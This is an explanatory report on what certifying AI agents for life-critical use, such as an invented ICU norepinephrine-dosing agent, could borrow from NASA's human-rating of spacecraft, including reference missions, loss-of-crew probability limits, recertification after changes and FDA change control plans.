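# What certifying AI for human-critical use could borrow from human-rating spacecraft

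## What human-rating is and how AI systems are approved today

Human-rating, called man-rating in older documents, is the process by which NASA shows that a space system can safely carry people. It covers design, testing and operation, and the NASA Administrator grants the certificate before the first crewed flight. A rocket that only launches satellites does not need human-rating, because owners can insure and replace satellites.

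Some of NASA's human-rating process looks worth copying outside spaceflight. NASA sets a tolerable probability of losing the crew, requires a way to abort (end the mission early and bring the crew to safety), and divides authority between the company that builds the vehicle and the agency that certifies it. AI systems are now taking on work in which a mistake can kill, and nobody issues a comparable certificate for them. How much of NASA's practice would carry over is an open question and depends a good deal on what NASA certifies and on what evidence.

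### What NASA means by human-rated

NASA's definition of human-rating has three tenets, which NASA (2023) repeats in its current technical standard. One is that the *total system* can safely carry out the missions people need it for. For the climb to orbit, NASA certifies the launch vehicle and the spacecraft together as one system. This system excludes the launch pad as a whole but includes the pad equipment that interacts with the vehicle once the crew has boarded. Ground control room software counts as critical if its behaviour could lead to a catastrophe or an abort.

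Another tenet is that the design must work with the people in it. This includes providing breathable air, but also using the crew as a source of safety. Zupp (1995), in *A Perspective on the Human-Rating Process of U.S. Spacecraft*, cites Gemini 8 and Apollo 13 as flights where having people on board saved a mission or a spacecraft. In its plain-language account of human-rating, NASA accordingly asks that the crew have enough control and awareness of what the vehicle is doing.

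The remaining tenet is that the crew can get out of danger, but NASA qualifies it. In the short definition, a human-rated system provides for safe recovery. In the overview of the requirements, NASA adds "to the maximum extent practical" and ties recovery to the level of risk its leaders have agreed to accept. This qualification allowed the Space Shuttle to fly for thirty years with no way for the crew to escape if one of its solid boosters failed.

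NASA wants to prevent catastrophic events, which it defines as the death or permanent disability of a crew member or passenger, or the unplanned loss of a major part of the crewed system if that loss could cause either. Such a loss counts as catastrophic even if everyone comes home unhurt. Permanent disability means lasting damage to a critical part of the body, such as a limb, an eye, the heart or the spine, and includes injuries that end a person's career in the occupation they trained for.

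Human-rating does not make spaceflight safe in the everyday sense. NASA's *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017) warns that the certificate should be read as approval only for carefully managed missions whose risks the agency has evaluated and found acceptable.

### The two governing documents

That 2017 document, NASA Procedural Requirements (NPR) 8705.2C, is binding within NASA and sets out who must obtain a certificate, when, and from whom. The technical requirements are in NASA-STD-8719.29, which NASA approved in December 2023. They cover system safety, human control of the system, and crew survival and aborts.

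The standard's text is considerably older than the standard itself. Until 2023, the technical requirements were a chapter of the procedural document. NASA then moved them unchanged into a separate standard because another of its rules bars technical requirements from directives. NASA's own experts submitted numerous comments during the comment period, and the agency accepted many of them but deferred the changes to a later revision. That revision is meant to align the standard with NASA's plans for the Moon and Mars and its changing partnerships with companies.

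Neither document appears to have been replaced yet. NASA's list of directives still includes revision C of the procedural requirements, with a second set of changes, although its listed expiry date is 10 July 2025. Many other directives on the list are also past their expiry dates, so this looks more like a late review than a withdrawal. A commercial standards catalogue lists NASA's technical standard as active and the most current version. NASA also has separate rules for missions beyond Earth orbit, *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (2024).

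NPR 8705.2C applies more narrowly than its title suggests. It binds contractors only as far as a contract or agreement incorporates it. It does not apply to foreign spacecraft unless an agreement says so, and it exempts the International Space Station and the Russian Soyuz by name because both have their own certification procedures. NASA astronauts have therefore spent a lot of time aboard vehicles that were never certified under it.

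### From missiles to company-owned capsules

The first American astronauts flew on converted missiles. Of the 37 Redstone missiles fired between 1953 and 1958, 13 malfunctioned in some way, according to NASA's *Mercury-Redstone Launch Vehicle*. That rate was tolerable in a weapon, but to put people on the Redstone, and on the larger Atlas and Titan, engineers added backup components and a launch escape system. According to Zupp, they also studied past failures to learn how much warning each kind gave. They could then determine whether a person would have time to trigger the escape system or a machine would have to do it.

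They also flew 17 test flights before Alan Shepard's flight in May 1961. One of the last carried a chimpanzee named Ham, who returned safely even though the engine produced too much thrust and the capsule overshot its target area. The team added another test flight to confirm the fix. It went perfectly, but the delay let the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit before Shepard flew.

NASA had no existing rocket powerful enough for the Moon programme, so engineers designed the Saturn launchers for crews from the outset. The Shuttle was a harder case because its crew sat close to two solid-fuel boosters that nobody could shut down once lit. Designers considered blowing out the head of a booster or severing its nozzle to stop the thrust, but the programme decided that either device would add more risk than it removed. Instead, they built extra margin into the boosters, especially the casing,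 the insulation and the seals between segments. In January 1986 a leak past those seals destroyed Challenger 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Columbia broke up during re-entry in February 2003, also killing its crew of seven.

Writing in *Aerospace America* forty years after the Challenger accident, Ariosto credits the two disasters with reshaping NASA's processes and its attitude to risk. The number of human-rating requirements rose and then fell. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, a 2011 presentation, counts 16 requirements in the 1998 version, about 59 technical ones in the 2003 version, and about 32 by 2008. The 2003 edition required that no combination of two failures could kill or disable anyone. The 2008 edition set the minimum at one failure and left the program to justify, by analysis, how much more protection each system needed. In the same edition, NASA acknowledged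 that no agency-wide list of technical requirements could guarantee a safe vehicle for every mission. The later rules prescribe less and require programs to justify more of their choices, which is probably the more useful precedent for a technology as varied as AI.

When NASA published requirements for commercial flights to the space station in December 2010, it avoided the word "human-rating". Clark (2010), in *'Human-rating' document hits the Web with new name*, quotes agency spokesman Michael Braukus, who explained that people might think a human-rated vehicle was safe for a trip to the Moon or Mars, when "the certification is tied to a specific mission". In September 2014 NASA signed contracts with Boeing and SpaceX under which the companies build, own and operate their capsules, while NASA certifies them and buys the flights. NASA certified SpaceX's Crew Dragon in 2020. Smith (2026),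 in *Next Crewed Boeing Starliner Flight Not Until 2028*, reports that Boeing's Starliner will not carry a crew again before 2028.

### How it differs from other approvals

A launch licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) mainly protects people who are not on the rocket, while those on board largely accept their own risk. A commercial flight with NASA astronauts needs both an FAA licence and NASA's certification, and the FAA's *Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act Incorporation* (2024) added rules for licensing such flights.

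The FAA also issues type certificates, which approve aircraft designs. Airlines can then fly aircraft built to an approved design on any route within its operating limits. NASA, by contrast, certifies a system for a reference mission with defined phases, length, environment and limits.

To get a medical device cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the manufacturer usually shows that the device is about as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. The riskiest devices go through premarket approval, a more demanding process in which the manufacturer has to prove safety and effectiveness directly.

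### AI agents and the missing certificate

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to carry out a task, rather than only answering questions. For example, a chatbot can tell a doctor the usual dose of a drug, while an agent with access to an infusion pump can deliver it.

A use is human-critical if an error by the system can kill or permanently disable someone. The boundary is a bit blurry, since a chatbot's wrong answer about a dose can also kill if somebody acts on it, so that use is human-critical too. Agents are the harder case because their errors can harm a patient without a person having a chance to catch them. The term describes a use, not a model, because the same language model can write a hospital's newsletter and run its pumps. Braukus's worry about the word "human-rated" also applies to AI, since people who hear that a model is "safe" may assume it is safe for jobs it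 hasn't been tested for.

No authority certifies an AI system as fit to be trusted with lives in general. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the White House Accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments by companies, creates such a certificate. The certificates AI companies advertise tend to cover something else. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, so certifying a company against it does not show that any particular model will behave well in an operating theatre.

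AI is approved sector by sector, and the sectors' processes have little in common. The FDA reviews AI as part of a medical device, for a stated purpose, and has authorised more than a thousand such devices, most of them for reading medical images. Aviation regulators approve software as part of the aircraft, using methods that trace code back to written requirements. Those methods suit neural networks badly, because a network's behaviour comes from training rather than from code an engineer wrote. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, but permission to run driverless cars has come largely from the states. California, for example, requires permits. A developer whose model was used in all three sectors would face several regulators with different ideas of what counts as evidence, none of whom would certify the model itself.

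### The infusion agent

This report uses an invented example to test each of NASA's mechanisms. A patient in intensive care has septic shock, a reaction to infection in which blood pressure collapses. A pump delivers norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. A nurse would ordinarily adjust the pump by hand, sometimes every few minutes, but in this example an AI agent does it.

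The agent receives beat-by-beat blood pressure from a thin tube in an artery, along with the heart rate, the status of the pump, and the patient's chart, including laboratory results and notes. Its task is to hold the average pressure at or above 65 millimetres of mercury, a common target. It may change only the flow rate of the norepinephrine, between a minimum and a maximum that a doctor has ordered. It cannot switch drugs, give a single large dose or change its own limits, but it can call the nurse. Researchers have already tested automatic controllers for drugs of this kind that compute the rate by a fixed formula. The infusion agent instead runs on a general-purpose language model so that it can take the chart into account, but this also makes its behaviour hard to predict.

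The agent could kill a patient by giving too little norepinephrine or too much. Too little leaves the brain, heart and kidneys short of blood. An overdose may raise blood pressure until a vessel in the brain bursts, or cause a dangerous heart rhythm. Switching the agent off is not a safe fallback, because the body clears norepinephrine within minutes, leaving a patient who depends on the drug without it.

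The reading can be wrong even when no equipment is broken. The pressure sensor has to be level with the patient's heart. If someone raises the bed without moving the sensor, the reading will be too high by 7 or 8 millimetres of mercury for every ten centimetres. The agent then turns the drug down in response to the false reading, and the patient's real pressure falls while the displayed pressure looks fine.

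One nurse watches four such beds, each with its own pump and copy of the agent. The nurse has a central screen and alarms, and can take over any pump by hand. But when an alarm sounds, the nurse may be at another bedside with both hands busy.

Under NASA's definition, certification would cover the sensor, the pump, the alarms and the nurse as well as the model. Even a thorough test of the model alone would miss the raised bed. The design would have to let a nurse who has not touched the pump for hours understand within seconds what the agent has been doing. It would also have to include a way to bring the patient out of danger after the agent has gone wrong.

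Today the agent's maker would submit it to the FDA as a medical device. The makers of those fixed-formula controllers could more easily have found a comparable device already on sale. Because the agent reads the notes and sets the dose, its maker would probably have to take one of the more demanding routes. The FDA would examine the instructions and alarms along with the software. But the safety of the whole arrangement depends on how many beds one nurse covers on a given night, and that would largely be for the hospital to decide.

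## What a certificate covers and when it lapses

A hospital can change how many beds one nurse covers without consulting the people who approved the infusion agent. NASA avoids this problem by writing the conditions of use into the certificate. It defines human-rating certification as the Administrator's documented permission to operate a system "within its prescribed parameters for its defined reference missions". A vehicle operating outside those parameters has no permission to carry a crew, even if it has often flown safely within them.

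### What a reference mission fixes

A reference mission describes a class of flights, and planners design each flight to stay within the limits of its class. For a capsule that serves the space station, the phases include boarding, launch, docking, a long docked stay, re-entry and landing. The phases matter because the crew's escape options differ in each. The capsule can pull away from a failing rocket during the climb, and once docked, the crew can shelter in the station or go home early.

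Mission length matters because parts age in orbit. NASA asks commercial capsules to last 210 days docked to the station, and the acceptable chance of losing the crew, 1 in 270, applies to a mission of that length. The environment includes radiation and, for a lunar lander, dust. A capsule built for the station has never had to cope with lunar dust, so its certificate is not evidence that it could.

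The configuration specifies which pieces fly together and when. If NASA launches an uncrewed propulsion module and later attaches it to an occupied spacecraft, the technical standard requires the module to meet some of the human-rating requirements as it approaches the crew, but the rocket that launched it never has to meet any. When several companies supply versions of one system, NASA's deep-space rules require each configuration to be certified.

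The program also has to write down what could go wrong. The standard suggests considering fire, collision, toxic air, falling cabin pressure and medical emergencies. For each, the program names what would keep the crew alive, such as a shelter or a rescue, and explains how that protection would survive the emergency. NASA expects people to keep challenging these scenarios and their assumptions throughout the design.

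All of this certifies a design. Before each flight, NASA separately checks that the certification covers the actual vehicle and flight plan. Under the deep-space rules, the program manager reviews whether maintenance has kept the vehicle in its certified condition and whether the flight stays within the reference mission. The manager also reviews anomalies from the previous flight and any changes in design, manufacturing or testing that could affect the risk to the crew.

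### How a change reopens certification

The deep-space rules tie recertification to events rather than a schedule. NASA repeats the certification after a substantial change in how the system is built or operated, or when building, testing or flying it exposes a gap in the earlier certification that raises the risk. A certificate can therefore become inadequate because engineers have learned something new, even if nobody has changed anything.

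The program manager, the director of Johnson Space Center or any of the technical authorities can reopen a certification after a change. The technical authorities are the officials who oversee safety, engineering and crew health independently of the program. The new certification, which NASA calls a "delta", covers only what the change affects.

Boeing's Starliner now faces a change of this kind, because the rocket it has always flown on, United Launch Alliance's (ULA) Atlas V, is no longer in production. According to *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026), only six are left, all assigned to Starliner, and some of their parts have a limited life. In September 2026 NASA and Boeing said they had begun working with ULA to certify its newer rocket, Vulcan, for the capsule. They still intend to use all six Atlas Vs, and Vulcan would replace any that become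 too old to fly.

In March 2025 the US Space Force certified the Vulcan rocket to launch national security satellites. The process involved 52 criteria, two demonstration flights and 114 hardware and software audits, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Clears ULA's New Rocket to Compete with SpaceX*. The certificate, though demanding, doesn't permit Vulcan to carry people. Satellites have no escape system, so the Space Force had little reason to assess how much warning the rocket gives before it fails.

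Anyone certifying Vulcan for a crew will also have to account for a problem that arose after the Space Force finished certifying it. Spaceflight Now's *ULA confirms successful solid rocket booster test as Vulcan anomaly investigation continues* (2026) describes an abnormal plume from one of the rocket's boosters during a launch on 12 February 2026. By August Vulcan was still not flying, and ULA hoped to resume launches before the end of the year, according to WFTV's *ULA aims to return Vulcan rocket to flight* (2026).

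The deep-space rules do not govern Starliner, but under the same logic, most of the work would concern the climb to orbit. A new rocket changes the forces on the capsule, the ways the launch can fail and the signals that should trigger an abort. It does not change the parachutes, so most of the evidence about them should stand. However, Starliner has no finished certificate to amend. Boeing is still redesigning thruster valves after failures on the capsule's 2024 test flight, and Wall (2026) quotes a statement that NASA is "uncertain" when the certification will come, in *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028*.

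### Design domains for cars and aircraft

Makers of automated vehicles use a similar concept, the *operational design domain*. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines it as the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function, such as the type of road, the weather and the time of day. California's 2023 permit for Mercedes-Benz to deploy its Drive Pilot system, for example, covered certain highways, in daylight, at no more than 40 miles per hour.

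A design domain is narrower than a reference mission, since it lists conditions but not the emergencies or how to escape each one. Rain can start mid-journey, so an automated car has to keep checking whether it is still inside its domain. NASA's concept lacks this feature, and NASA relies mostly on people to do the checking, before the flight and from the ground.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adopted the term in its guidance on machine learning. In a 2024 concept paper, it separates the conditions in which the whole system operates from the domain of the learned component, which the designer describes by measurable parameters and their ranges. For a camera that finds runways, these might be distance, height, angle of approach and visibility. The designer can then check that the training and test data cover the ranges, and can add a monitor that detects input outside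 them. The paper is not binding, but EASA proposed more formal guidance in 2025.

This approach would suit the infusion agent's blood pressure signal, because engineers can state a range for blood pressure. It would work badly for the agent's reading of the chart, since nobody can state the range of a nurse's free-text notes. The maker could make the domain checkable by limiting the agent to structured entries such as laboratory values, but that would also remove much of the reason for using a language model.

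### Changes approved in advance

The maker of an authorised medical device ordinarily has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A maker that regularly retrains its AI software could therefore have to apply repeatedly. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device, and the agency finalised its guidance on such plans for AI two years later.

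The plan starts with the specific changes the maker intends to make. A protocol then sets out how the maker will gather data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and what performance the new version must reach. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release any update that is described in the plan and meets the protocol, without applying again. Other significant changes go through the ordinary process. The maker must also keep the device within its intended use.

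A 2019 FDA discussion paper that preceded these rules gives a hypothetical example from intensive care. Software monitors a patient's vital signs and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Under terms agreed in advance, the maker may retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as it still catches real emergencies. The maker later finds that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead. That might well help patients, but it is a new claim outside the agreed changes, so the maker has to apply again.

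Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system that keeps learning after it goes on sale does not need a new assessment for changes the provider specified at the first one.

Such a plan depends heavily on the test protocol. In a delta certification, NASA's officials review the changed system before it flies, whereas under a change control plan, the FDA reviews the protocol and then trusts the maker to run the test honestly on a version that did not exist at the time of approval.

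### What aviation assumes of a specification

Aviation regulators are stricter about software. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) starts from DO-178C, the standard for software on aircraft. For the most critical software, developers have to trace every requirement forward to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that no requirement calls for counts against the applicant even if it works. A specification is complete, in this sense, when neither trace has gaps.

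A companion standard, DO-330, covers the software tools that developers use to produce or check aircraft software. Approval of a tool carries over if nothing has changed. If only the tool's surroundings have changed, the applicant has to show that the new surroundings are equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant analyses the effects and requalifies the parts that need it. Zietsman emphasises that approval lapses by default unless the applicant shows that it still holds.

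Zietsman argues that AI agents cannot meet the first of these standards. But a reviewer can check the text that governs an agent, such as its standing instructions or a policy file, before deployment. Zietsman would therefore hold that text to aviation's rules. It should define success, explain how someone will verify it, and state when the text itself stops being valid. According to Zietsman, no regulator in the nine sectors surveyed requires this.

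The account of aviation is fair, but tracing shows only that the software meets its requirements, which can be complete and still wrong. MCAS, the flight-control software involved in two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, much as it was designed to. The infusion agent could likewise follow complete and consistent instructions and still reduce the drug for a patient in a raised bed.

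DO-178C assumes that developers can derive software from its requirements, and Zietsman gives two reasons why this fails for AI. First, a model's internal values come from training, so nobody can trace them to requirements. Second, a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. The second reason seems much weaker, because developers can remove most of the randomness and the model is still just as hard to trace.

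Even the point about training does not rule out every neural network, as Zietsman's own example shows. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, has a large table that gives the correct response to every situation its designers allowed for, so engineers can check a neural network against the whole table. The deeper problem with AI agents is probably that they have no such table. Nobody could write down the right norepinephrine dose for every combination of blood pressure trend, laboratory result and nursing note.

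The step from the agent to its governing document is the most doubtful one. A reviewer can check the instructions, but the agent also reads material that changes by the hour, and this can affect its behaviour as much as the instructions do. More importantly, aviation requirements have force because inspectors reject code that does not match them, whereas a model may fail to follow its instructions. Zietsman concedes that a complete document cannot control a model's behaviour, and makes only the more modest claim, which holds up, that stated expiry conditions give people an auditable reason to look again.

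Zietsman scored 34 governing documents on seven principles, and 32 fell below the threshold. None stated when it would cease to be valid. The sample is small and AI models did the scoring. Zietsman also devised the test, and acknowledges the circularity. No data yet link low scores to failures. Still, it is fairly easy to tell whether a document contains an expiry condition, and harsh scoring would not explain why none did.

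The claim about regulators is less convincing for medical devices. An infusion agent's instructions would be part of the device's software, so the FDA could presumably already require a review when the maker changed them.

Zietsman's most useful addition is to have the developer list a case's assumptions in advance so that somebody can watch them, whereas NASA's rules deal with a gap once somebody discovers it. The case for ACAS Xu, for example, assumes accurate sensors. If the sensors are wrong, the case fails even though the network still matches its table and no version or date has changed. The case for the infusion agent fails in the same way when the bed is raised.

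### A reference mission for the infusion agent

A reference mission for the agent might look like this. The figures are invented, and a real maker would have to justify each one.

| What the mission fixes | For the infusion agent |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with septic shock who already receive norepinephrine and have a pressure sensor in an artery |
| Phases | Handover from the nurse, steady control, gradual withdrawal of the drug, handover back |
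| Length | Up to three days; a nurse checks the sensor's height every four hours and whenever the bed moves |
| Surroundings | One named intensive care unit, with no more than four beds per nurse |
| Configuration | One version of the language model with fixed instructions, one type of pump, one concentration of norepinephrine |
| Emergencies | False pressure reading, blocked or empty drug line, sudden bleeding, lost network connection, a nurse who cannot come at once |

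A new version of the language model falls outside this mission, even if it scores better on every published test. In principle, a delta certification would cover only what had changed. Engineers can say with some confidence that Starliner's new rocket doesn't affect the parachutes, but nobody can yet say which parts of a retrained language model are unaffected. The new version may treat any note in any chart differently, so the maker would have to repeat all the tests of the agent's decisions, though the evidence for the pump and the alarm hardware would stand. The maker would also need control over which version runs, since an AI company can update a model on its own servers overnight.

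The second drug could be vasopressin, which doctors often add when norepinephrine is not enough. If the agent adjusted both drugs, it would be doing a new job with new ways to cause harm, and the certificate clearly would not cover it. The case is harder when a doctor starts vasopressin by hand while the agent continues with norepinephrine. The certificate would not cover that either, because the table as it stands does not include other blood pressure drugs. The nurse would then have to take over the pump just as the patient got worse. The maker should therefore test this combination and write it into the mission from the start.

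The certificate does not cover another hospital by default, but DO-330's rule for changed surroundings offers a sensible way to extend it. The hospital and the maker would have to show that everything in the table still holds. This check cannot be a formality. Hospitals mix norepinephrine at different strengths, for example, and the agent controls only the flow rate, so at a hospital that uses a solution twice as strong, the same flow delivers twice the dose. Certifying hospital by hospital would be stricter than current practice, since the FDA authorises a device for an intended use and not for a list of hospitals.

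### Whether certificates would freeze the product

Developers could object that AI products change every few months, so a certificate for only one version would leave patients with an outdated agent while a better one waited for approval. Some patients could die because of the delay.

Change control plans address much of this problem. The maker of the infusion agent could agree with the FDA on a fixed set of tests using recorded and simulated patients, including many cases where the bed is raised. The plan could specify how closely a retrained version must hold the target pressure and how quickly it must call the nurse. An update that passed could go into use immediately. Repeating tests is also far cheaper for software than for rockets. A new version can be tested on thousands of recorded cases in a night, while Boeing has to launch a capsule to see how its thrusters behave in orbit.

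The reply works best when the maker controls the model and retrains it for one purpose. A general-purpose model changes for reasons unrelated to blood pressure. Its developer may want it to write better code, for instance, and the maker of the infusion agent could not have described the effects of that in advance. The FDA expects a plan to list specific changes, which a plan covering any difference in the next version would not do. The agency could accept a plan under which every new version repeats the entire set of tests, but that would extend the present idea considerably and depend on the tests catching faults that nobody had predicted.

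The maker could instead stay with the old version, but only as long as the model's developer keeps running it. Boeing is in roughly this position with the Atlas V. A model with openly available weights (the values learned in training) would avoid that problem, because the maker could keep its own copy, and weights do not age the way rocket parts do. The maker would still have to fix security flaws in the software around the model, and those fixes are also changes.

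For an agent that people can set to almost any task, the objection concerns what to certify, because nobody could write a reference mission that covered everything the agent might do. A regulator could still certify one version for one human-critical use, such as this infusion. The developer could then change its general product freely, as long as the version at the bedside stayed the same until its replacement passed certification.

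## How NASA sets and calculates the acceptable chance of losing a crew

For each reference mission, NASA also sets the highest probability it will accept of *loss of crew* (LOC), meaning the death or permanent disability of one or more crew members. At an LOC probability of 1 in 270, NASA would expect one such loss in every 270 missions. An accident that permanently disables one astronaut counts the same as one that kills the whole crew.

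### Thresholds, goals and certainty

In its technical standard, NASA defines a *safety threshold* as the minimum tolerable level of safety for a given reference mission. A *safety goal* is a long-term target for missions that NASA flies repeatedly. The head of the responsible directorate sets both, and the Administrator approves them.

*Current Issues of the Safety Goal and Safety Threshold Policy* (Groen, 2011), a presentation from NASA's safety office, traces the policy to the edition of the human-rating rules that let programs decide how much backup each system needed. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA from outside, liked the change but warned that it would work only if everyone agreed on what "sufficiently safe" meant. In 2009 the panel asked NASA to state the acceptable levels of risk. It had already complained in 2006 that before a recent Shuttle launch, officials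 had concentrated on two of 569 known potentially catastrophic hazards without estimating the overall chance of a catastrophe.

Under the policy, NASA will not accept a vehicle that falls short of the threshold. A vehicle between the threshold and the goal may fly, but the program has to keep making it safer.

The standard also requires NASA to specify a degree of certainty. Nobody knows the true probability of losing a crew, so analysts calculate a range of possible values and how likely each is. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1 in 500 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 50. The mean is 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0038, or 1 in 263. The vehicle would narrowly fail if NASA required a mean no greater than 1 in 270, even though its risk is probably 1 in 500, but it would pass if NASA required 80% certainty that the risk is below 1 in 270.

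For flights to the space station, NASA chose to use the mean estimate of the chance of losing a crew. The mean gives some weight to unlikely but very bad possibilities, though it doesn't limit how uncertain the analysts may be.

### The limits for flights to the space station

Sources disagree about the limits NASA set for ascent and entry. According to Spaceflight Now, the requirements of December 2010 allowed a mean 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew over a 210-day station mission, and 1 in 1,000 each for launch and re-entry. A year later, Ed Mango, the head of NASA's commercial crew program, told an interviewer that the limits were 1 in 500 for ascent and, independently, 1 in 500 for entry (Boing Boing, 2011).

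NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2015) limits the mean chance of losing a crew to 1 in 500 for ascent and entry combined, and NASA kept that limit in a later revision. This fits the 2010 figures, because two phases at 1 in 1,000 each add up to about 1 in 500. Mango's figures, as published, can't be right, because two phases at 1 in 500 each would come to 1 in 250, a higher risk than the 1 in 270 allowed for the whole mission.

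The combined limit is slightly looser than separate limits for launch and entry because a company can make up for a riskier entry with a safer launch. Mango said in the same interview that NASA did not want companies to reason this way, so NASA seems to have given up something it cared about.

NASA also changed the overall figure in March 2015, setting a limit of 1 in 200 that does not count help from the station, such as inspections of the capsule's heat shield. The aim was to measure how well the design itself withstands debris. The contracts Boeing and SpaceX had signed six months earlier kept the figure of 1 in 270. NASA also limits the risk of loss of mission, in which a flight does not achieve its objectives, to a mean of 1 in 55, several times the risk it accepts of losing a crew.

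Mango said the overall figure is so much worse than the figures for launch and entry mainly because of micrometeorites and orbital debris. If ascent and entry together reach their limit of 1 in 500, the overall limit of 1 in 270 leaves a risk of about 1 in 590 for seven months in orbit.

After the Columbia accident, the head of NASA's astronaut office asked for a much stricter limit of no more than one projected fatal accident in 1,000 flights. This soon proved technically unachievable, according to Fox Business' *NASA's Latest Capsules Expected to Pose Greater Risks Transporting Astronauts*.

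### How the calculation works

NASA calculates the chance of losing a crew with a probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts start with an event that could begin an accident, such as an engine failure, and work out the sequences of events that could follow. They multiply the probabilities of the events in each sequence, then add up the results for the sequences that end in the loss of the crew. The probabilities come from tests of parts, earlier flights and, where data are scarce, expert judgement.

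A real assessment includes many paths to losing a crew, but a hypothetical capsule with three dangers shows the method. Its rocket fails on 1 launch in 100, and when that happens, the abort system fails to pull the capsule clear 5% of the time. The probability of losing the crew is 0.001 during entry and 0.002 from debris over 210 days in orbit.

| | First estimate | More debris | Weaker abort |
|---|---|---|---|
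| Launch failure and failed abort | 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.0020 |
| Entry | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Orbital debris | 0.0020 | 0.0030 | 0.0020 |
| **Whole mission** | **0.0035 (1 in 286)** | **0.0045 (1 in 222)** | **0.0050 (1 in 200)** |
| Ascent and entry only | 0.0015 (1 in 667) | 0.0015 (1 in 667) | 0.0030 (1 in 333) |

Adding the probabilities slightly overstates the total risk, because a crew can be lost only once, but with values this small the error is about a tenth of one percent.

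On the first estimate, the capsule meets both the overall limit of 1 in 270 and the limit of 1 in 500 for ascent and entry. If analysts raise the debris estimate to 0.003, the capsule fails the overall limit with no change to the hardware. With debris back at 0.002 and an abort system that fails 20% of the time, the capsule fails both limits. With no abort system, the LOC would be 1 in 77. NASA lets companies count the abort system in this calculation, but not as one of the backups required by the rules on failure tolerance.

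The same calculation helps a designer decide how to allocate money and weight. A perfect abort system would lower the first estimate from 1 in 286 to 1 in 333. Shielding that halved the debris risk would instead lower that estimate to 1 in 400, so the shielding is the better choice if both options have the same cost and weight.

LOC also depends on the length of the mission. If the danger from debris grows in proportion to time, the same capsule on a ten-day flight has an LOC of about 1 in 627, less than half the risk of the longer mission. An LOC therefore means little unless the reader knows which mission it describes.

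### One capsule and four ways to judge it

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how NASA planned to apply its limit on the chance of losing a crew to Boeing's and SpaceX's capsules. Its report, *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018), found that four parts of NASA were preparing to judge the capsules in different ways, differing on the limit itself, the model of orbital debris, and whether to count precautions such as using the space station's cameras to check a docked capsule for damage.

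NASA updated its debris model in 2014, after setting the original requirement. The new model covers a wider range of orbits and debris sizes, and accounts for what the debris is made of. It also makes any given limit harder to meet, but the limit becomes easier to meet when the inspections are counted.

The last column of this table applies each method to the invented capsule. It assumes that the probability of losing the crew to debris is 0.002 under the old model and 0.003 under the new one, and that inspections lower the latter to 0.0025. The other columns give GAO's findings.

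| Who judges | Limit | Debris model | Inspections counted? | The invented capsule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency certification review | 1 in 150 | New | Yes | 1 in 250, passes |
| Program office | 1 in 270 | Old | No | 1 in 286, passes |
| Contracting officer, for Boeing | 1 in 270 | Old | No | 1 in 286, passes |
| Contracting officer, for SpaceX | 1 in 270 | New | No | 1 in 222, fails |
| Program's chief safety officer | 1 in 200 | New | No | 1 in 222, passes |

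The capsule would meet Boeing's contract but not SpaceX's. In one example from GAO, both companies could miss the program's limit of 1 in 270 but meet the agency's limit of 1 in 150, because only the agency included inspections in its calculation. In another, Boeing could meet the 1 in 270 limit under the old debris model but miss even the 1 in 150 limit under the new one. GAO concluded that the risk NASA was accepting depended on which office presented the results.

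For years, it was also unclear whether the companies could meet any strict version of the limit. *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* reports that a member of the safety advisory panel called the loss-of-crew estimate the program's "number one safety-related concern". The program's deputy manager later told another advisory committee that NASA expected both companies to meet the requirement or come close, according to SpaceNews.

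GAO recommended that the four parties agree on a method and write it down before certification. NASA only partly agreed. It replied that it had recorded its risk tolerance in a May 2011 memo, which contains the 1 in 150 threshold, and that the program was accountable for meeting the stricter 1 in 270. NASA said the program would openly request a waiver if a capsule missed that figure. GAO objected that this still did not settle which debris model to use or whether to count inspections.

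In the end NASA used the LOC limits in the contracts. The program documented that Boeing had met its requirement in August 2019 and that SpaceX had met its own in March 2020, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. The two results may not be comparable, since in 2018 the contracts still called for different debris models. GAO also asked NASA to record what it had learned from using LOC as a threshold. NASA agreed, but in August 2025 officials said they would do this after Boeing's certification review, which has since been delayed again.

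### What the flight record did to the estimates

*Recalculating risk*, in The Space Review, describes a 2017 speech in which Bill Gerstenmaier, then NASA's head of human spaceflight, compared early and late estimates of the Shuttle's risk. Before the first flights, models estimated the chance of losing the crew at between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000. After updating the models with flight data, NASA calculated that the chance on the first flight had been 1 in 12. By the end of the program in 2011, it was 1 in 90.

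FAA's *U.S. Human Space Flight Safety Record* (2025) counts 135 Shuttle flights, of which two, Challenger and Columbia, ended in the loss of the crew, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 500 on every flight, the chance of losing two or more crews would have been about 3%. At 1 in 5,000, it would have been about 1 in 2,800. Bad luck is therefore unlikely to explain why the record was worse than the more cautious early estimates, and it can't plausibly explain the gap from the most optimistic ones.

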